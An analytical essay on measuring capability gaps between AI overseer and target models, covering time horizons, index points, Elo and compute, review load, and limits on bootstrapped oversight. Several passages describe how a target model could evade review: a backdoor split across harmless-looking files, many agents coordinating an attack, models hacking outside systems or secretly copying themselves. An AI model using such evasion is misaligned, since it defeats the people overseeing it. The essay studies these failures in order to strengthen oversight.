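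Part of the gap probably comes from whose completion times were used. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR's horizons are therefore based on how long tasks take someone new to a project, whereas an estimate for an OpenAI researcher is presumably based on someone who knows the project well.

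A constant gap of this kind would not affect the measured step between two models. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If so, a doubling on METR's tasks has corresponded to less than a doubling on OpenAI's.

### Doing a task and checking the result

A time horizon measures how long a task takes to do. An overseer only has to judge the target's result, not repeat the work, so the relevant time for oversight is how long the result takes to check.

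METR's original suite provides little information about checking because a program marks every task. The suite is therefore limited to work that a program can mark, which is one of Witkin's objections in *Against the METR graph*. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, so an automatic check can pass work that a careful reviewer would reject.

Checking time also depends on what the overseer is checking for. In the 8-hour task of speeding up the trading program, the overseer can check the speed by timing the program. To check that the program still gives the right answers, the overseer needs a good set of test cases. Checking for a backdoor could take longer than writing the code did. The tests may not include the input that triggers the backdoor, so the overseer has to understand the code well enough to rule one out.

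The available data on whether checking work is easier for models than doing it are mixed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of those to launch them. That fits Leike's view that evaluation is often easier than generation, although the two sets of assignments may differ in length, and nothing in a training run deliberately hides its faults. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is also a form of checking, even as their time horizons on other tasks grew.

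How checking time grows with doing time matters more for a chain of overseers than whether checking is easier at any one level. Suppose that work which takes t hours to do takes c hours to check, where

c = t^γ / 8

If γ is 1, checking always takes an eighth as long as the work itself. An overseer that can handle a 1-hour review can then check 8 hours of work, which is 3 doublings longer. The table gives the largest step for other overseers and values of γ, assuming an overseer's horizon is the same for reviews as for other tasks.

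| Longest review the overseer can handle | Largest step, γ = 0.75 | Largest step, γ = 1 | Largest step, γ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.0 doublings | 3.0 doublings | 2.4 doublings |
| 16 hours | 5.3 doublings | 3.0 doublings | 1.6 doublings |
| 256 hours | 6.7 doublings | 3.0 doublings | 0.8 doublings |

A fixed limit in doublings makes sense only if γ is 1. If γ is 1.25, a limit of 2.4 doublings is right for the first overseer but three times too large for the last.

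γ could be above or below 1. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Most of the time goes into finding the faults, and the final change may be only a few lines that a reviewer can read quickly, which would keep γ low. But a longer project has more parts that can interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if the reviewer has to consider every pair, checking time grows faster than the project.

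METR could measure a model's ability to check work much as it measures task time horizons. It would give people finished work with planted flaws, time how long they take to find the flaws, and then run the overseer model on the same reviews. A curve fitted to the results would give a checking horizon, which could be much shorter or longer than the model's ordinary time horizon.

People still do much of the checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. According to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day in October. If each agent workday took an hour to check, a researcher would spend 5.7 hours a day checking.

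Some of this work can be split up. METR wouldn't count searching a 10-million-word text for a few hidden items as one long task, because many readers could each take a section. Similarly, even an overseer with a short horizon could look for backdoors by running many copies of itself if each backdoor sits in a single file. But if the target spreads a backdoor over several files that look harmless separately, a copy that reads only one of them will miss it.

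## Serial speed, number of copies and quality

A company can make its AI much harder to oversee without training a new model. If it moves model A to chips that are twice as fast, A gives the same answers, so its benchmark scores and ECI stay the same. Its time horizon also stays the same, because METR measures tasks by how long they take humans. Ten copies of A that each work alone get the same scores as one copy. But staff who had just enough time to read everything A wrote can read only half of its output on the faster chips, or a tenth of the output of ten copies on the original chips.

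A test score usually reflects only quality, meaning how good one instance's work is regardless of how long it takes. However, a time limit favours a faster model, and copies that pool their work can outscore a single one, for example when a verifier picks the best of 100 solutions.

The three-way split comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all. In the notes' baking analogy, a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

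Speed and number of copies are not interchangeable. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Parallel workers need a task that can be split up, and they lose time communicating. According to the notes, a fast worker can do nearly anything a comparable crowd can do. The main exception is that a crowd may have more varied knowledge, though copies of one model mostly lack that variety.

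It is hard to estimate how much extra workers add, even when they are people rather than copies of a model. One commenter on the notes calculated that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine AI agents that worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem and shared their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, about 89 hours each, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked several times as many hours in total as the two people, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the number of copies and how much from speed or quality.

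### What one order of magnitude might buy

Ryan Greenblatt quantified serial speed, number of copies and quality in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He imagines a company whose AIs have just taken over AI research, so that removing all but five or ten of the humans would slow progress by less than 5%. His median guess is that better algorithms would then add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year.

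A company could use that gain in many ways. Greenblatt suggests one split that seems feasible to him, in which each OOM yields 3 times the copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human professional skill. He later added that putting all the effort into quality might yield only 1.3 or 1.4 SDs, because many advances that make a model cheaper or faster don't improve its quality. If so, a developer who only wants a smarter successor will usually also get one that is faster and can run in more copies.

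At the start, he guesses, the company could run 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed. Six OOMs multiply the copies by 3⁶ and the speed by 1.25⁶:

| | At the start | Factor | After six OOMs | Greenblatt's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 20,000 | 729 | 14.6 million | 20 million |
| Speed | 50x | 3.8 | 191x | 200x |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | 2,781 | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |

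The last row is instances times speed. The rounding adds over 40% to it, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

Greenblatt gets the 50x by multiplying factors of 5 for raw speed, 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting how much compute each task gets and switching to a faster, cheaper model when that model is good enough. The product is 60, which he rounds down. A developer who measured only how fast the model produces text would report 5x for the same system, so a stated speed needs a definition as much as effective compute does.

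### Two scales for quality

"Twice as fast" and "three times as many" have obvious meanings, but "better" needs a scale. Greenblatt offers two, both based on differences between people in the same profession.

The first is rank. He suggests that each OOM improves a model's rank by a factor of 20, which would take a model from the level of the world's 1,000th best software engineer to that of the 50th best. For models better than any human, he asks how many Earths one would have to search to find someone as good. A model ten times better in rank than the best engineer would match the best engineer across ten Earths.

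The second scale assumes that skill in a profession follows a normal distribution and measures it in standard deviations (SDs) above the median. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone 4 SDs above ranks about 63rd. Someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

The scales disagree about which steps are equal. On the SD scale, a gain of 1.2 SDs is the same step everywhere, but its effect on rank grows towards the top:

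| Starting level | Rank among 2 million | Rank after gaining 1.2 SDs | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | 230,000 | 4x |
| 1 SD above | 317,000 | 28,000 | 11x |
| 2 SDs above | 45,500 | 1,400 | 33x |
| 3 SDs above | 2,700 | 27 | 101x |
| 4 SDs above | 63 | best of 5 Earths | 318x |

Over six OOMs, measuring improvement by rank gives a very different result from measuring it in SDs. Greenblatt starts with a model equal to the 10th best AI researcher, or roughly the 100th best in similar fields. Improving those ranks by a factor of 20 six times gives a level a little over 7 SDs above the median, while adding 1.2 SDs six times gives about 11. He thinks the limit of human variation is probably 7 to 9 SDs, so the final system is about as good as a person could conceivably be on the first measure and clearly beyond that on the second.

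He prefers SDs overall. He expects rank to work better among top humans, where AI has historically advanced more slowly than the SD scale predicts, but to predict progress that is too slow above that level. He argues that the best Go program that could be built today might be only 3 to 8 OOMs above the point where programs first beat the best human, yet perhaps no number of Earths would produce a person who could beat it.

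### The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations

The data that Greenblatt cites concern quality. The 3x and 1.25x are his judgement about a plausible split.

Greenblatt starts with exams that both people and models have taken. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranges from 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) on the SAT, the American college entrance test, to 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam, and averages 1.2 over the five exams he lists. He puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. OpenAI's reasoning models suggest a similar figure. In programming contests and on the AIME mathematics contest, o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

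A comparison with human brain size gives higher estimates. People whose brains are 12% larger than average (one SD) score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Twenty such increases multiply brain size by roughly ten, which would give 6 SDs per OOM of training compute if compute grew in proportion to brain size, or 3 SDs if a tenfold increase in compute made the model only about three times as large. This extrapolates a correlation among ordinary brains to sizes far beyond any brain that has existed. Greenblatt also warns that age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ, and gives the estimate little weight.

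The other comparison is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for a bit less than 3 times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs per OOM. But comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast, and he suspects the figure would be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.

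Results from language models therefore support about 1 SD per OOM, and the rest of the 1.2 comes from weaker analogies. Six OOMs would add 4.8 SDs at 0.8 per OOM and 24 SDs at 4 per OOM. Greenblatt says the estimate is a bit above 1 with "huge error bars", and he expects a lower value at today's level of capability than after full automation.

He checks the result with a second estimate, based on time. Suppose AI takes 2 years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs, and full automation then produces 5 years of ordinary progress in one year. The AIs would gain 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the other method. But both inputs are illustrations. If the first stage represents 3 years of ordinary progress instead of 2, as in another of his examples, the gain is about 5 SDs.

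The SD scale is supposed to use the spread within a profession, but the exam figures use the spread among everyone who takes the exam, who are probably less alike. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much compared with the other errors. He is more concerned that gains may stop being useful somewhere above the human range, and that an AI that matches experts at a whole job may be far better than them at some parts of it.

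### The review load

The effect of speed and copies on oversight is easier to calculate. The amount of work that needs checking grows with the product of the two. If reviewers have a fixed capacity and can check 10% of a model's work, one OOM on Greenblatt's split leaves them with

10% / (3 × 1.25) = 2.7%

| Gain in effective compute | Work produced | Share that reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
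| None | 1x | 10% |
| 1 OOM | 3.75x | 2.7% |
| 2 OOMs | 14x | 0.7% |
| 6 OOMs | 2,781x | 0.004% |

If the model slips one backdoor into its work and reviewers pick what to check at random, these shares are also upper limits on the chance of catching it. The calculation ignores the possibility that better models write code that takes longer to review, which would lower the chance.

The company may not notice the change. Suppose the model produces 1,000 pieces of work a day, 1% of them are bad, and reviewers check 100. They find one bad piece a day on average and miss nine. After one OOM, the model produces 3,750 pieces a day. Reviewers who still check 100 will still find one on average, but they will now miss 36 or 37.

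The faster an agent works, the more it does before someone answers an alarm, and hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this. If the answer takes a day, an agent at 50 times human speed does 50 days' worth of human work in that time, and one at 200 times does 200 days' worth.

Something like the first problem has already happened in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice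 the load.

The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If each reviewer's capacity stayed fixed while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold and the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the share with comments would fall to 19% (39% × 1.5 / 3.1). The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

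He and colleagues found no drop in quality, which they measured by how often developers undid merged changes. But that measure misses many defects, including any backdoor that nobody has noticed. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. The models improved during the study, and the data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of developers using AI more.

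Open-source AI projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub. The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed near 80% for those without traceable AI use. Among people who run fleets of agents, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Such agents were not yet common in early 2024, so part of the difference between the groups probably reflects how these people already worked. Review comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half for everyone.

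### Copying the overseer

However, a company can also copy and speed up its AI overseers. If it spends a fixed fraction of its computing power on checking, and the overseers gain as much speed and as many copies as the targets, the audited share stays at 10%. The company that He and colleagues studied moved partly in this direction, with AI reviewers covering about 19% of its pull requests at first and 84% by the end.

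Anthropic relies on AI overseers on a much larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system later reads the agents' records and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human.

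Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, and people see about one in every one to two million of them through this channel, though staff also check the agents' work in other ways. No team of humans could read that many records, so this monitoring has to be automatic, and the few cases that people see depend on what the monitors classify as serious.

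The number of agents is a poor measure of capability on its own. Anthropic's 30,000 agents already outnumber the 20,000 instances in Greenblatt's starting point, but his instances run at 50 times human speed and match the world's best researchers.

Copying the overseer stops helping where a person has to approve the result. Suppose a change takes ten days, nine for AI work and AI checks and one for a human's sign-off. If the AI part becomes ten times as fast, the whole process takes 1.9 days, and more than half of that is the sign-off. However fast the AIs become, the process can't become more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. This creates strong pressure to drop the human step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other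 developers insist that people stay involved in every review.

Sequential steps set another limit. In a bootstrapping chain, A has to finish checking B before B can be trusted to check C. If each check includes a trial that takes three weeks of real time, ten checks take at least thirty weeks, whether the company runs one copy of each overseer or a million.

The same limit slows the development of new models, because experiments take time and computing power even when researchers think faster. This gives overseers some time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a figure nearer 8, and Anthropic's own estimate implies something like 40. A developer has to finish each check much sooner if the correct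 figure is 5 than if it is 40.

More copies also don't make up for an overseer's weaknesses. Suppose one copy misses 40% of backdoors. If three copies made independent mistakes, together they would miss only 6.4% (0.4³). But copies of the same model tend to miss the same backdoors, and if the overlap is complete, the three together still miss 40%.

The targets' copies may not act independently either. If hundreds of agents worked together on an attack, an overseer that reads one agent's record at a time could miss the plan, and testing a single agent doesn't measure what hundreds can do together. Attacks by a company's own models have already happened. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. *Measuring AI R&D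 Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research, and proposes tracking that separately.

### Which combinations people could still oversee

Assuming that nobody has trusted AI overseers much better than today's best models, Greenblatt thinks humans probably could not control 20 million instances running at 200 times human speed and 6 SDs above the human range. At 4 SDs above, with strict limits on speed and copies, he thinks the AIs "might just barely be controllable" if people did a great deal of auditing. The AIs would have to do far less work in total and wait at various points for humans to respond. In fields where each result builds on a long series of earlier ones, he thinks people could keep up only by deliberately slowing the work down.

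He also considers a company that moves as fast as it can and has strong security against human attackers but little interest in controlling its AIs. He gives it perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of avoiding the worst security failures, such as AIs secretly running copies of themselves on a large part of the company's computers. He doesn't derive these odds from a model or an experiment.

On his scale, a model reaches 4 SDs above the human range after about four OOMs. By then the company could run 81 times as many copies as at the start, at 2.4 times the speed. To stay within the limits he describes, the company would have to leave most of that capacity unused or use it for something other than running more of the target.

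## Converting between units, and why they rank jumps differently

Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude (OOM) is a conversion rate between effective compute and skill. Developers would need conversion rates between the other units too. Suppose a company's trials suggest that an overseer can handle a target up to 5 points ahead of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the only measurement of the next model is its time horizon. The company has to convert one unit into the other before it can apply the 5-point limit.

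### Index points and time horizons

Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon. They fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of these models, and used the rest to check it. The result is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on their original scale. Adding ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 to C doubles the horizon. At about 24 ECI points per unit, that is a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI itself gives roughly 5 points per doubling, as of the index's launch.

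The formula works well for long trends. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, which converts to a 7.6-fold longer horizon each year, or a doubling about every 4 months. That is close to the 131 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for models released since 2023. It does less well for individual models:

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, original suite | Difference in doublings |
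|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | +1.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes | −0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes | −0.4 |

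In the fit, capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Most of that variation is between old models and new ones. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the formula predicts 5.6 doublings and METR measured 4.7, which is a tolerable error for a step that large. From Claude Opus 4 to o3, it predicts 1.3 doublings and METR measured 0.1. Models that a developer would pair as overseer and target are usually about a doubling apart, so the error can be as large as the step between them.

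Most single benchmarks predict horizons worse than the combined score does. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and a straight line can easily fit so few points well.

### Training compute

Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability comes from compute alone using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes. On average, C rose by 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute, which is about 9 ECI points or 2.1 doublings of the time horizon. The increase ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across the families.

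*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, gives a cruder estimate by plotting METR's horizons against estimates of physical training compute. Tenfold more compute goes with a fivefold longer horizon, but the fit is loose (R² = 0.73). When the fit includes only four GPT models, the factor is 3.2. Newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, and according to the post, the plot can't separate the two effects. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

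| Change | ECI points | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles | 4.5 to 5 | 1 |
| 10x effective compute, from the Llama families | 7 to 11 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 10x physical compute, plus the better algorithms that came with it | | 1.7 to 2.3 |

Whether to count better algorithms depends on the question. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Since horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as many OOMs a year, horizons would double half as often. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, they find that AI could reach a 1-month horizon at 80% reliability 7 years later than if the simple trend continued. They call their experimental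 evidence limited, and their model assumes that software could not keep improving rapidly without more compute.

A rate that includes algorithmic progress may be right for a forecast over several years. A developer who already knows which algorithms it will use in its next training run needs the rate for compute alone to forecast that run.

Anthropic said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less than 4x the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus, although it scored much better on coding. The two models are 0.14 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, which converts to a factor of 2.3 at the average Llama rate and 3.2 at the least favourable one. Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible if Anthropic was measuring general capability.

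### Elo points

The cleanest conversion between compute and Elo comes from the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex programs of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training, played them against each other and recorded the best Elo rating at each level of compute.

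On every board, the ratings stay flat at the level of random play, rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and then flatten at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute adds about 500 points, so doubling the compute adds 150. That gives an expected win rate of 70%, which Jones rounds to two thirds.

Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with *a* draws beats a player with *b* draws in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of games, because each draw is equally likely to be the highest. This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce equation with compute as each player's strength, and it gives exactly 400 Elo points per OOM of compute. Jones suggests that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but says the match could be a coincidence.

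According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. But the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute probably doesn't apply to language models. Arena's top model in November 2026 led an old version of Llama 3 by 249 points. At the Hex rate, that lead would take only about 3 times the compute, which is far too little for more than two years of progress. Easy prompts shrink the gaps on Arena, whereas a stronger Hex program can exploit every mistake.

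A score on a fixed test also converts into Elo points if each problem counts as an opponent:

step = 400 × log₁₀(new odds of success / old odds of success)

On the coding test in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the rise from 38% to 64% is a step of 185 Elo points. Whether the new model would therefore beat the old one 74% of the time depends on what counts as a win.

Suppose both models attempt each problem, and a model wins if it alone succeeds. If draws count as half a win, the newer model's expected score is 50% + (64% − 38%)/2 = 63%, which gives it a lead of 92 points. Leaving out draws gives a lead of 185 points if the problems are all equally hard and the models succeed independently, but an infinite lead if the newer model solves everything the older one does and more, because it never loses. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

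### Two steps that change places

Three models from 2025 show how much the choice of unit can matter. The ECI values come from Epoch AI's earlier table and the horizons from METR's enlarged suite:

| Step | ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 139.2 to 139.9 | 0.7 | 60 to 101 minutes | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4 to o3 | 139.9 to 144.3 | 4.3 | 101 to 121 minutes | 0.26 |

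The step from Opus 4 to o3 is six times as large as the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 when measured on the ECI, but about a third as large when measured in doublings of time horizon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has overseen Opus 4 successfully, a company might prohibit oversight across any larger step. That rule would allow Opus 4 to oversee o3 if the company measures steps by time horizon, but not if it uses the ECI.

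The reversal could be due to measurement error, because the intervals for the three horizons overlap heavily (32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 58 to 170 for Opus 4, and 74 to 201 for o3). Whether it holds depends on where Opus 4 falls between the other two models. If its horizon were 85 minutes, the geometric mean of their horizons (60 and 121 minutes), the two steps would be equal in doublings, and 85 is well inside its interval. The intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty about the steps, since the models' errors are correlated. The original suite gives the same order, with steps of 0.6 and 0.1 doublings, but most of its tasks are also in the enlarged suite.

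The comparison on the ECI has a different flaw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 139.2 with an allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens, while Opus 4 had 16,000. With 16,000 tokens each, the step between them is 1.65 points instead of 0.7, still much less than the 4.3 points from Opus 4 to o3. Ho and colleagues' separate fit gives steps equivalent to about 1 and 6 points. The current ECI values will differ somewhat, but a refit would have to change the difference between the two steps by more than 2.5 points to reverse their order, far more than the 0.7 points by which Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 changed between editions.

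Sometimes the model that is ahead in one unit is behind in another. According to tdo, METR first estimated horizons of 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which puts Gemini a full doubling behind. On the ECI, the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 6.3 points ahead of Opus 4, which converts to a lead of 1.4 doublings.

Physical compute and the ECI can differ just as sharply. The ECI rises 13.5 points from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, from 136.5 to 150.0. At the average Llama rate, that corresponds to nearly 30 times the effective compute, yet GPT-5 probably used less physical compute than GPT-4.5. A company with a limit on physical compute would have let GPT-4.5 oversee GPT-5, even though the ECI gap between them is three times as large as the one between Opus 4 and o3.

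Ho and colleagues give an even stranger example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as a monthly rate of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹² times per year, or over 200 million times.

### Different mixes of skills

Two units can give different sizes for the same step even if both are accurate, because they cover different skills. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the ECI also includes a lot of mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on the mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME, Opus 4 scored 60% and o3 scored 84%. The large gain from Opus 4 to o3 raises the ECI score, but METR's tasks barely test mathematics.

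The earlier table of predicted horizons fits this explanation. The horizons METR measured were 1.5 and 2 times as long as predicted for the two Claude models, but somewhat shorter than predicted for o3 and GPT-5. The Claude models seem to be better at software than their general capability suggests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to be worse at it than its general capability suggests.

More testing would not remove this kind of disagreement. If a company's overseer has to check code, the company should choose a unit that covers code and expect it to mismeasure steps in other subjects.

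### Floors and ceilings

Claude Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested in Anthropic's benchmark of 405 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, according to results Epoch AI collected. Its successor, Mythos 5, therefore can't score higher on that benchmark. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, a step of 59 Elo points.

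The ceiling may also be below 100%, in which case the size of a step depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitGym estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. If a model improved from 50% to 60%, the step would be 70 Elo points on the raw scores. Rescaling would change the scores to 77% and 92%, and the step to 223 points. Epoch AI says that the choice of ceiling makes little difference to its current results, but it would matter more as models approached the limit.

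The same effect appears in the board game Hex, where perfect play sets a known ceiling. Each additional row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Ten times the compute could therefore add 500 Elo points on a 9×9 board and nothing on a 5×5 board, where the program already plays perfectly.

### Curved relations between scales

An exchange rate such as "9 ECI points per OOM" assumes a straight line. Epoch AI warns that a linear ECI doesn't make other quantities linear in ECI points, and the Llama models suggest that compute is one of the exceptions. Meta trained all sizes within each of these generations on about the same amount of text, so compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters:

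| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B to Llama 2-70B | 10x | 18.4 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1-8B to Llama 3.1-70B | 8.8x | 10.0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B | 5.8x | 2.5 | 3 |

The two Llama 3.1 steps are similar in compute, at 0.94 and 0.76 OOMs, but the first is four times as large as the second in ECI points. If a developer used small models to convert a safe number of points into a limit in OOMs, the limit would be too strict for large models, which gain fewer points per OOM. Where large models gain more points per OOM than small ones, the limit would be too loose.

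The evidence for this curve is weak. Ho and colleagues also found a lower rate for Llama 3.1 than for the older families and could not explain it. Their fit gives about 11 points per OOM for Llama 2, compared with 18 in Epoch AI's table, so the data don't determine the lower end of the scale very well either.

### Settings and harness

The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two results from the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose environments are all solvable by humans. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

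The change of harness converts to a step of about 1,110 Elo points, although nobody retrained the model. The exact number is unreliable because small differences in scores near 100% change the result a lot. A score of 99.5% would have given about 830 points. But a company that tested its overseer with one harness and its target with the other could badly misjudge the size of the step between them, or even which of the two is more capable.

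The standard harness is better for comparing the models themselves. A test of a particular overseer and target should give each the harness it will actually have, because poor tools make an overseer weaker.

Harnesses can also change the order of steps. METR ran several models through its old and new harnesses on the original tasks:

| Step | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 0.7 doublings | 0.4 doublings |
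| o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 doublings | 1.1 doublings |

Some of the difference between harnesses must be chance. When METR repeated the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the enlarged suite, the gap was about 1.1 doublings with both harnesses.

### Measurement error

Even with identical settings, measurement error can be as large as a typical step. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of 2, or one doubling, in either direction.

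When METR enlarged its task suite, its time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The step between the two models grew from 4.0 to 5.9 doublings. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the step grew partly because of a change in what the horizon measures.

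In Epoch AI's earlier table, GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, and o1 has 140.8 at medium and 140.7 at high. Extra thinking probably doesn't make these models less capable overall, so differences of up to about 0.4 points may be noise. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 is not much larger, at 0.7 points.

Converting adds the error in the conversion rate to the error in the measurement. Suppose a developer plans to use 3 times as much effective compute for its next model, a step of about 0.5 OOM. At the Llama rates, this equals 0.7 to 1.2 doublings of the time horizon, and the model's actual horizon could easily differ from the prediction by another half a doubling or more. If the developer's limit is one doubling, it can't tell from the conversion whether the step is allowed. It can use the conversion as a warning before training, but would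 still have to measure the finished model in the unit of its limit.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

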